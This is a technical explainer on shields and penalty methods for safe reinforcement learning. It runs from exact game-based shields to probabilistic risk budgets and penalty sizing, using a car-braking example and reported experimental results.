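The run starts in the winning region (if it doesn't, no shield exists for this rule). From any state in the region, whatever label comes next, at least one action keeps the game in the region. The shield permits only such actions, so it always has something to permit. No state in the region breaks the rule unless the environment has already done something that the abstraction excludes. This guarantee holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it covers an untrained agent acting at random as well as a fully trained one.

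The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation while doing only what the abstraction allows. To show that this interference is minimal, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that fits everything observed so far and gives every development the abstraction allows a positive probability. Because the rule is a safety property, the forced violation takes only finitely many steps, so it has a positive probability in this MDP whatever the agent does after taking the action. A shield that permitted the action would therefore fail in at least one environment that fits the abstraction.

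This makes the shield the least restrictive one that works in every environment fitting the abstraction. It may still block actions that are safe in the real environment. For example, it forbids closing the valve at 3.5 litres, because the tank could run dry within three seconds. Closing it would be harmless if the building never draws more than half a litre per second, but the abstraction does not include that limit.

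### What happens if the abstraction is wrong

Both arguments depend on the abstraction covering everything the real environment can do. Suppose the designer didn't allow for a wet road, where the first attempt to brake has no effect. The shield lets the car accelerate from (7, 2) to (4, 3). The agent brakes, but the car slides on to (1, 3), and a crash is now certain.

In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won once the environment does something outside the abstraction. The shield then permits every action and gives no protection. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls for a fallback in states outside the winning region. This may be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk.

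A more cautious abstraction has a cost too. If it allows the brakes to fail at any step, it also allows them to fail at every step, and then a moving car can never be sure of stopping. The winning region shrinks to the states in which the car is parked, and the shield never lets it start. (Shields that tolerate a small probability of violation, the subject of the next section, avoid this.)

Writing the abstraction also takes much of the effort. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) attributes the limited use of shielding in reinforcement learning, despite its well-developed theory, to a lack of convenient tools and the expertise that modelling requires. The paper's Python library, TempestPy, builds the shield and connects it to Gymnasium, a widely used interface for training environments. The user still has to supply the model and a function that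 translates each observation into a state of the model. The library generates the model automatically only for its own grid worlds.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, the shield needs information about which actions are safe in which states.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

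A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice. At (5, 2), the list is "hold" and "brake". A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, passes safe choices on, and replaces unsafe ones.

A pre-shield lets the agent make the final choice, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of allowed actions, known as an action mask. Several common algorithms have versions that do. The shield also has to classify every action at every step. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the software has time to verify only one or two actions, an agent restricted to those cannot explore enough to learn properly. A post-shield only has to check the proposed action and know one safe alternative.

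A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and with a policy that has already finished training. The agent needs no information about the shield, but the designer has to decide what replaces an unsafe action. In the original construction, the replacement is arbitrary but fixed for each situation. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Pranger and Könighofer list other options: a standard action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action with the highest estimated return. If actions are continuous, like steering angles, the shield can choose the safe action closest to the proposed one.

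Krasowski and colleagues note that if the shield always substitutes the same emergency action, the agent gathers a disproportionate amount of experience with that action. Choosing safe replacements at random spreads the experience evenly but makes the behaviour more random.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a carelessly integrated post-shield can slow learning. However, replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance when Krasowski and colleagues compared it with masking and with choosing the closest safe action. They tested five learning algorithms on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and every method kept the system safe. The result may understate what pre-shields can do, because the researchers had to devise their own mask for continuous actions. It could offer only a box-shaped set of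 actions, which may leave out many safe ones.

### What reward should a corrected action receive?

Suppose the agent proposes "accelerate" at (5, 2) and the post-shield substitutes "hold". The car travels two cells and earns 2 points. Many algorithms store an estimate of the return for each action in each state, called a Q-value, and update it after every step. Here it is unclear which Q-value the 2 points should update, since the agent proposed one action and the car performed another. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to handle this:

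| Method | Update for "accelerate" (proposed) | Update for "hold" (executed) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 points | None |
| Penalty | 2 points minus a penalty | None |
| Safe action | None | 2 points |
| Both | 2 points minus a penalty | 2 points |

When the shield replaces a proposed "accelerate" with "hold", Alshiekh and colleagues always update the policy with the executed action, "hold", and consider two ways to treat "accelerate". If "accelerate" receives the same reward as "hold", the agent has no reason to stop proposing it, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it. If "accelerate" is punished instead, the agent can learn that the action is unsafe without ever crashing, but the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid it. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training in both cases.

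Recommendations differ on whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the action executed in its place. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ties the reward to the action the shield chose, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also advises learning from the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues think the answer depends on the algorithm. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions their own policy did not choose, so an update for the executed action suits them. On-policy algorithms assume the data come from their current policy, so they should do better with an update for the proposed action.

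The evidence on penalties is mixed. In the pendulum and quadrotor experiments, a penalty for each intervention improved training. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route. A designer will probably have to try training with and without a penalty.

### Does the agent still learn the best policy?

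Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning on small problems, provably converge to the best policy if training continues long enough. Alshiekh and colleagues show that they still converge with a shield. They combine the environment and the shield into one product MDP, like the product of the environment and the monitor in the previous section. A pre-shield removes some actions from this MDP, and a post-shield changes what some actions do. The result is still an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on all MDPs converges on this one.

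The first of the argument's two conditions is that the learner must, in general, observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The tank's agent needs the shield's state for the same reason it needed the monitor's. Without it, the post-shield would seem to carry out "close" at some times and not at others. For simple invariants, the agent often needs no extra information. For example, the car's distance and speed already determine which actions the shield permits under G(not collision).

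The second condition is that the shield's corrections stay the same over time or follow fixed probabilities, because otherwise the learner's environment keeps changing. *RECREG* weakens this condition for shields that improve during training, proving that Q-learning on the product still converges with probability 1 if the shield's misclassifications disappear over time and the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action.

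The agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits. With an exact abstraction, the car's shield permits every run that never touches the wall, because such a run never leaves the winning region. From (6, 2), the agent can therefore still find the best safe run, which returns 4.61, but no longer the crash that returns 7.23. A coarse abstraction may also exclude some good safe policies. Many algorithms based on neural networks have no convergence guarantee, and adding a shield does not give them one.

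### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks in 2017, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | No crashes, and never more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Negative rewards during training | No negative rewards |
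| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Negative rewards during training | No negative rewards |
| Car driving around a block | Never hit a wall | 2 s | Still crashing at the end of training | Never crashed |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers | Not stated | Similar score | Similar score, rule never broken |
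| Hot water tank | Level limits and the three-second valve rule | Under 1 s | Found the best policy | Found it much sooner |

The driving task shows that a shield may need very little information. A neural network learned to steer the car using its exact position and heading, while the shield's input showed only which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. This gave the shield enough warning because the car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees.

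In the 2018 conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced Seaquest with a maze game modelled on Pacman. The shield for this game took less than 7 seconds to build, and from the first episode the shielded agent cleared the maze without meeting the ghost.

The absence of violations follows from the proof, and the abstraction was exact in the grid worlds, so those tests did not cover the case where it is wrong. The experiments are more informative about learning speed. The shielded agents learned faster on most of the tasks, partly because a correction lets the agent update several actions at once, up to four if it submits three ranked actions and the shield rejects them all. On the 9 × 9 grid, the unshielded agent that instead received a large penalty for violations never reached the reward of the others.

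*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar, more recent result for a drone that had to deliver packages while a second drone flew in the same area. The shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never had a collision in five training runs. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it took many times longer and collided often. The shield had taken over the hardest part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. However, the article notes that a restrictive shield can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states may help the agent understand the task.

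### When the rule changes while the agent is running

So far the rule has been fixed before training. A robot exploring unknown ground cannot have a fixed rule, because each obstacle it discovers adds another area it must never enter. Building a new shield from scratch at every step may take too long. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because even a grid of 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

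The software in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) builds one shield per cell before deployment. Each shield enforces only the rule "never enter this cell". While the robot moves, the software selects the shields for the cells that turn out to be blocked and allows only the actions that all of them permit.

This intersection is not yet a safe shield. For example, a robot that can't stop or reverse might face a corridor that ends in a fork, with an obstacle in each branch. The shield for the left obstacle lets the robot enter the corridor because it can turn right, and the shield for the right obstacle lets it enter because it can turn left. At the fork, the two shields have no permitted action in common. The software therefore treats such dead ends as unsafe and repeats the backward search, which also rules out entering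 the corridor. This search is faster than a new one because the intersection has already eliminated many transitions. Corsi and colleagues prove that it gives the same result as building the least restrictive shield for the combined rule from scratch.

A newly discovered obstacle can also leave the robot in a state where the new shield has no safe action. To prevent this, each shield treats everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so the robot can always stay safely within the area it has already seen. If the next shield doesn't cover the robot's current state, the old one stays in force until a later one does. The researchers prove that, under these rules, the robot never collides and always has a permitted action, as long as all obstacles stand still.

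The tests used a simulated vehicle and 70 randomly generated navigation problems at each of three grid resolutions. Preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. During the run, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it. That is still slow for a vehicle whose simulated time step is 0.1 seconds. The vehicle also got stuck in some runs, a known problem with shields.

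In this work the rule changes but the model of the robot's motion stays the same. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the shield's model is learned from data and changes as the agent gathers more. To improve that model, the agent sometimes has to try actions that the current shield would block.

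## How is the rule enforced when outcomes are random or the dynamics unknown?

If a car's brakes can fail at any step, a shield that must rule out every collision has to keep the car parked. But if the brakes fail only one time in ten, a long series of failures is very unlikely, and the designer may accept a small probability p of a collision so that the car can move. The rule then becomes "satisfy G(not collision) with probability at least 1 − p".

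To enforce this version, a shield needs both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Some shields use probabilities supplied by the designer, and others estimate them from data before or during training.

### The risk of an action

A policy's violation probability is the chance that a run under it ever breaks the rule. Every state has a lowest achievable violation probability, which the agent attains by acting as safely as it can from that state on. For the car, this means braking at every step. Braking can fail, which leaves the speed unchanged, but holding speed and accelerating always work.

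At speed 1, the car hits the wall only if the brakes fail d times in a row, so the least achievable probability is 0.1 at one cell from the wall, 0.01 at two cells and 0.001 at three. At speed 2, working brakes slow the car to speed 1 and it moves one cell. If they fail, it moves two cells and is still at speed 2. Writing f(d, v) for the least achievable probability gives

f(d, 2) = 0.9 · f(d − 1, 1) + 0.1 · f(d − 2, 2).

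At two cells this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, because a failure means an immediate crash. At three cells it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, because a failure leaves the car one cell from the wall at speed 2, too close to stop. At four cells it drops to 0.0199, and at five cells it is 0.011, because the car usually survives a first failure.

Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of a state-action pair as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible:

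risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · f(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At (5, 2), braking has a risk of 0.011. Holding leads to (3, 2), so its risk is 0.109. Accelerating leads to (2, 3), where a crash is certain. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits the actions whose risk is at most 0.05:

| Distance at speed 2 | Risk of braking | Risk of holding | Risk of accelerating | Permitted at 0.05 |
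|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 0.109 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 0.0199 | 0.19 | 1 | Brake |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.109 | 1 | Brake |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.0199 | 1 | Brake, hold |
| 7 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.271 | Brake, hold |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | All three |

This shield requires six cells for the car to hold its speed and ten for it to accelerate, whereas the shield for reliable brakes required four and seven.

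At a distance of two or three cells, no action meets the threshold. The car can end up there even if the shield approved every step. For example, the agent brakes correctly at (4, 2), but the brakes fail and the car moves to (2, 2). Pranger and Könighofer call such states dangerous, and their shield then permits only the least risky action, which here is braking. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead permits every action within a set margin of the safest one.

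Designers often compute the risk over a limited number of steps to save time. One code example for TempestPy, the shielding library by Pranger and Könighofer, uses a horizon of 15 steps. The horizon has to be long enough for a violation to occur within it.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. On slippery tiles, it slid north or south with probability 0.1. Averaged over five training runs per setting, the agent with either shield earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid world, the agent had to avoid an adversary. The adversary could make any move in the shield's model, and the threshold was 0. The shielded agent soon learned to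 reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid it.

### Why small risks add up

A threshold on each action's risk does not limit the risk of the whole run. If every step carries a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the agent's chance of breaking it within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The risk of an action doesn't show this, because the definition assumes that the agent plays safe afterwards, but the agent may take another permitted risk at the next step. Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the car is at (10, 2). The shield permits accelerating to (7, 3), which has a risk of 0.037 if the agent then brakes at every step. But the agent can instead brake to speed 1, roll forward until it is two cells from the wall, and then brake again. The shield permits each of these actions, and the total violation probability is 0.045.

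*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* acknowledges that its own shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

Any constant risk per step makes a violation certain over an infinite run. In a finite model, the violation probability can stay below 1 only if the agent can reach states where it can remain without risk, as a car can when parked. If a task has no such states, the designer has to limit the rule to a fixed number of steps.

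### A risk budget carried in the state

One remedy is to give the agent a budget for the whole run and record how much is left. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining budget q to the agent's state, which becomes (s, q). Later work calls their method ProbShield. The run starts with q = p. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

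- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is no higher than the current budget.
- Each next state's budget is at least its least achievable violation probability.

The first condition keeps the agent from exceeding its budget, and the second ensures that it always has an action that fits within the budget. Together they imply safety. Once a run has broken the rule, its violation probability is 1, so its budget must be 1 too. The average budget over all runs starts at p and never rises, so at any time the share of runs that have broken the rule is at most p.

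The next table applies this to the car that accelerates at (10, 2), with p = 0.04. At each braking step, the agent reserves the minimum budget for the case where the brakes fail and keeps the rest for the case where they work.

| Step | State reached | Budget left | Least budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | (7, 3) | 0.0400 | 0.0370 |
| Brake, brakes work | (5, 2) | 0.0143 | 0.0110 |
| Brake, brakes work | (4, 1) | 0.0038 | 0.0001 |
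| Hold | (3, 1) | 0.0038 | 0.0010 |
| Hold again | (2, 1) | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |

At (7, 3), the brakes fail with probability 0.1 and leave the car at (4, 3), where the least violation probability is 0.271. The agent has to reserve 0.1 × 0.271 = 0.0271 for brake failure. The remaining 0.0129 is for the 90% of cases in which the brakes work, so the budget in those cases is 0.0129/0.9 = 0.0143. The last row breaks the second condition, so the shield blocks the second hold. That hold is the extra rolling that raised the total to 0.045 under the per-step threshold.

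The agent may also choose between actions at random. At (3, 1), it can hold with a probability of up to 0.31 and brake otherwise, and the maximum of 0.31 uses up the budget. A shield that only permits or forbids actions would rule out this kind of random choice, even though the best policy within a probability limit may require it.

The safety guarantee applies from the first training step to every policy in the extended environment that depends only on (s, q). With exact least violation probabilities, the best policy within the limit also remains available. In practice the software computes approximations, which must not be too low. Ordinary value iteration, the standard algorithm for such calculations, approaches the true values from below, so it understates the risk if it stops early. The researchers used a variant that also provides an upper bound. As this bound tightens, the best return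 under the shield approaches the best safe return, provided some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

All this depends on knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety, which were known in the experiments. These covered six tasks, with p between 0.001 and 0.05. In one, the agent filled a data buffer and had to avoid using the fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps. In another, a version of Pacman, the model had over 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. It also outperformed two algorithms that build the limit into the training objective (discussed in the next section), which seemed to learn the limit but did not earn a good reward on every task. However, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one when crossing a bridge over lava, because the shortest route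 was too risky and it had to find another.

### An allowance for each step

In ProbShield, the agent has to choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action, which makes learning harder. *RECREG* leaves the agent's actions as they are and gives each time step its own allowance. The allowances ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … add up to at most the limit ε for the run.

The software trains a task policy to pursue the reward and a backup policy to minimise the violation probability. At step t, the shield, which is called recovery-based, estimates the risk of the task policy's action assuming that the backup takes over afterwards. If that risk is below εₜ, the shield permits the action. Otherwise the backup chooses the action. An earlier method, Recovery RL, measures the risk assuming that both policies stay in use. *RECREG* argues that this blocks more actions than necessary, because the backup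 alone can rescue the agent from more situations.

When the shield rejects an action, the task policy assigns it a value of zero. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, so the agent learns to prefer permitted actions.

For an episode of T steps, the simplest allowance is ε/T. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, this is 0.0005 per step, which is very strict. At (7, 2), even holding speed has a risk of 0.011, so the backup takes over and brakes. For an infinite run, *RECREG* suggests

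εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to ε. With ε = 0.05, the first step gets 0.030 and the tenth only 0.0003, so nearly all the freedom comes at the start, whether the agent needs it then or not. A third option is to keep a running balance and deduct only the chance of a violation at the current step. Deducting an action's entire future risk would count the same risk several times.

The main theorem in *RECREG* states that the violation probability of the whole run is at most ε if the backup's own risk at the start is below ε. But the proof leaves out any risk incurred while the backup acts. Suppose ε is 5%, the first step has an unavoidable risk of 4%, and the agent can then avoid all further risk. The 4% exceeds the first allowance of 3%, so the backup acts and incurs it. The later allowances still add up to 2%, and the task policy may use them all, for a total of about 5.9%. The violation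 probability is therefore bounded by the backup's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances, not by ε. A designer who wants a total of at most 5% should subtract the backup's initial risk first and divide only the remainder into allowances.

*RECREG* compares its exact mode, which knows the transition probabilities, with ProbShield on four tasks:

| Task | Required probability of safety | *RECREG*: safety | ProbShield: safety | *RECREG*: return | ProbShield: return |
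|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Grid with coloured zones and bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

*RECREG* fell below the target on media streaming, and ProbShield did on the grid with bombs. Both shortfalls are within the stated margins of error, so they may be due to chance. *RECREG* had the higher return on all four tasks, although in theory ProbShield permits the best safe policy and *RECREG* may not. The paper attributes *RECREG*'s higher return to ProbShield's larger action space, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

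### Estimating the probabilities before training

Engineers seldom know the exact probabilities, but they can often test the system. If an engineer tries the car's brakes ten times, the chance that they work every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they do, a shield built on the observed frequencies would put the chance of brake failure at zero and let the car hold its speed at (4, 2), where the true risk is 0.19.

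In *Robust Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated probability with a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with a chosen level of confidence. The shield assumes the worst values within these ranges. For the brakes, 95% intervals look like this:

| Tests | Failures | Interval for the failure probability | Worst-case risk of braking at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
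| 10 | 0 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 0.029 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield would not let the car hold its speed at (6, 2) after 100 tests, because that leads to (4, 2). After 1,000 tests it would. (The researchers' own shield uses a risk budget, like ProbShield, but calculates it with the worst-case probabilities.)

The guarantee holds only if all the intervals contain the true values, and the experiments used an overall confidence of 95% that they do. In that case, every policy that the shield permits breaks the rule with probability at most p, from the first training step. The 5% chance of error covers all the transitions together, so a larger model must allow a smaller chance of error for each one and therefore needs more data.

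Testing also cannot show that an outcome is impossible, because the upper end of the interval for its probability stays above zero however many tests are run without it occurring. The user therefore has to specify either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If that minimum is 1%, for example, the software can stop looking for further outcomes once the lower ends of the known outcomes' intervals add up to more than 99%. A later section describes an impossibility theorem that arises from the same limitation.

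The experiments used two versions each of media streaming, the grid with bombs and Pacman. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair from a simulator and compared their robust shield with one built on point estimates (single best guesses). The point-estimate shield often earned a good reward but frequently fell below the required safety with small and medium samples. The robust shield met the requirement wherever the software could build it. With small samples it was overcautious and the agent earned less, but with more data the agent's returns approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement.

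These safety measurements are rough because they rest on only 45 evaluation episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has about a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a violation. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of the robust shield's safety than the experiment is. The experiment is more informative about the point-estimate shield, whose failures show that the statistical problem occurs in practice.

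### Estimating them during training

*Robust Shielding* collects its data before computing a shield, so it needs a simulator or existing records. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* assumes that the agent can only start from the initial state and act, so the data collection must also be safe. The designer specifies which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, the software counts the outcomes to update its probability estimates and periodically computes a new shield.

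The paper considers several ways to estimate a model from counts. One is a point estimate that includes some imaginary observations, so that unseen outcomes don't get a probability of zero. If the brakes have worked ten times out of ten, this method can put the probability of failure at 1/12. Another uses confidence intervals. Suppose the interval for an action's risk runs from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it. The robust shield is safer, but it may block actions that would show whether the true figure is 12% or 28%. In the extreme case, the robust shield prevents all exploration and never improves.

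*RECREG* has two modes for unknown probabilities. The model-based mode estimates transition probabilities from counts and calculates the risk from them. It assumes that if an action is too risky, the violations show up within a known number of steps H. Its guarantee requires the agent to have visited every state-action pair a number of times of the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the tolerated error, which must be smaller than the step's allowance, and δ is the chance that the estimates are off by more than that. For 100 states, a horizon of 20 steps and a tolerated error of 0.0005, the first two factors alone come to 1.6 × 10¹¹. No experiment could meet this condition, so the theorem shows only that the method becomes safe with enough data. It doesn't show that a trained agent has reached that point.

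The model-free mode learns a safety critic, a function that estimates from experience how likely a violation is if the agent takes a given action and the backup then takes over. The safety guarantee holds only in the limit, as the agent keeps trying every state-action pair. Early in training, the critic may rate a dangerous action as safe, in which case the shield permits it.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a learned critic with a risk budget that limits the expected cost. The expected cost is equal to the violation probability if each run costs 1 when it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If costs can vary, a cost of 10 in one run out of a hundred gives the same expected cost as a cost of 1 in one run out of ten, although the violation probabilities differ.

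If the critic estimates that the agent's chosen action exceeds the risk budget, the ProSh shield mixes it with the action that has the lowest estimated risk. Suppose the car is at (5, 2) with a budget of 0.05 and the agent chooses to hold its speed. If the critic correctly estimates a risk of 0.109 for holding and 0.011 for braking, the shield brakes with probability 0.60 and holds with probability 0.40, which brings the average risk to about 0.05. If the critic wrongly estimates 0.04 for holding, the shield always allows it, and the true risk is more than twice the budget. The researchers prove an upper bound on the expected cost that applies throughout training and depends on the critic's error. They also prove that the method preserves the best policy within the budget, but only if the environment is deterministic.

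The guarantees therefore differ in what they limit, when they start and what they assume:

| Shield | What it limits | From when | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each action | The risk of each permitted action, not of the run | First step | Correct transition probabilities |
| ProbShield | Violation probability of the run | First step | Correct transition probabilities |
| *RECREG*, exact | Violation probability, up to the backup's initial risk plus the allowances | First step | Correct transition probabilities |
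| Robust shield | Violation probability, with a chosen confidence | First step after sampling | Samples for every state-action pair, and known transitions or a minimum probability |
| Adaptive shield, robust version with confidence intervals | The risk of each permitted action over a fixed horizon, with a chosen confidence | During training | Known transitions |
| *RECREG*, model-based | As in exact mode, with a chosen confidence | After enough visits to every state-action pair | Violations show up within a known horizon |
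| *RECREG*, model-free | As in exact mode | In the limit | Unlimited visits to every state-action pair, and a known horizon |
| ProSh | Expected cost, up to the critic's error | Throughout training | An accurate critic |

For the threshold and the adaptive shield, the limit does not apply in states where every action is too risky and the fallback takes over.

### Where measured safety fell short

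*RECREG* tested its two modes for unknown probabilities on nine small tasks, with ten training runs each, and measured safety over the last 100 training episodes. Four tasks required a safety probability of 0.95 or 0.96, and both modes met all four targets. The other five required 0.99, and each mode missed four of them. Most of the misses were small, with measured values between 0.967 and 0.986. The largest was on the small Pacman task, where the safety probability was 0.894, meaning the agent broke the rule in about one episode in ten. That result is labelled only "RECREG", which appears to refer to the model-free mode.

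On the same task, Q-learning without a shield was safe in only 40% of episodes, so the shield still prevented most violations. The model-based mode reached 0.984 but earned a reward of only 0.063, compared with 0.912 for the other mode. According to the paper, deviations from the target occur mainly in larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration are harder. A target of 0.99 also leaves less room for estimation errors than one of 0.95.

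*RECREG* also tested a neural-network version on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The agent saw only the screen. The software learned a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and estimated the risk of each action from 512 simulated continuations of 30 or 50 steps.

The researchers trained agents under two separate rules. The first required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never to run out of oxygen and never to be hit. In LTL, the part about surfacing reads

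G((surface and X not surface) implies G(surface implies diver)).

The formula is stricter than the description. The inner G includes the current step, when the submarine is still at the surface, so the formula requires a diver on board even before the first dive. Replacing the inner G with X G would fix this. The second rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

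The comparison included the same learning algorithm without a shield, an earlier shield that also used a world model, and an algorithm that penalises violations. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Method | First rule: return | First rule: violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Second rule: return | Second rule: violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
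| *RECREG* | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| Earlier shield | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| Penalties | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |

The shields made little difference to violations of the first rule, which largely describes good play anyway. Under the second rule, *RECREG* reduced the violation rate by about 86% without lowering the return. It had the highest return under both rules, though its lead over the earlier shield under the second rule was within the margin of error.

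None of the theorems on total risk covers this experiment. The researchers set the allowance to 0.01 at every step, and an episode of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the allowances can add up to far more than 1. The learned world model's risk estimates may also be wrong.

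## Can costs and penalties teach the agent to obey the rule?

A shield needs a model of the environment or enough data to estimate one. A designer who has neither can leave every action available and penalize violations in the training objective, so that the agent learns to avoid them. The size of the penalty is either fixed in advance, or the training algorithm adjusts it.

### How large must the penalty be?

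Suppose a shortcut earns the agent 10 extra points but ends in a collision 2% of the time. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2 points, so the agent still gains 8 points on average by taking the shortcut. The penalty has to exceed 500 before the agent prefers the long way round. If the shortcut causes a collision only 0.2% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 5,000. The penalty needed depends on how risky such shortcuts are, which the designer rarely knows before training.

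Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty in tasks without discounting:

penalty > (r_max − r_min) · D / C

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, and D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. C is roughly the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of finishing safely. For the shortcut, with a reward range of 10, a single decision and a difference of 2%, the formula gives 10 × 1/0.02 = 500. The researchers prove that with any larger penalty, the best policy also has the lowest achievable violation probability.

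C and D are hard to measure, so the practical algorithm sets the penalty from the gap between the agent's highest and lowest current return estimates. Choosing a very large penalty to be safe can slow training, as larger penalties did in a small grid world with lava where a quarter of the agent's moves did not go as intended.

Discounting shrinks the penalty for distant collisions. At a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.0066, so a penalty of 500 shrinks to 3.3. This matters if the decision that makes the collision unavoidable comes long before the collision. It does no harm if the agent can still brake two steps before the collision, because the penalty then carries nearly its full weight.

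Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate this effect for environments without randomness. They assume that once a crash has become unavoidable, it follows within H steps, and that the agent then pays a penalty C at every step forever. Every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The car from the earlier sections earns between 0 and 3 points per step, and it hits the wall at most two steps after losing its last chance to stop. With γ = 0.9, C has to exceed 3/0.81 − 3 ≈ 0.70 per step, which is equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 7. For a drone that can fly too far from its charger and crash 50 steps later, the same rewards and discount factor would require a C above 579 per step.

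### When no penalty is large enough

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which no penalty of any size produces the right behaviour. The agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state, and it has two actions. The first always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever. The second action is better under the rule because the first always breaks it.

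The penalty favours the first action. With a discount factor of 0.8, being stuck forever counts as five single visits (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5), so a 30% chance of it counts as 1.5 visits. The second action is therefore penalised more than the first, and raising the penalty widens the gap. The reward depends on the expected number of visits to bad states, whereas the rule concerns the probability of no visits at all.

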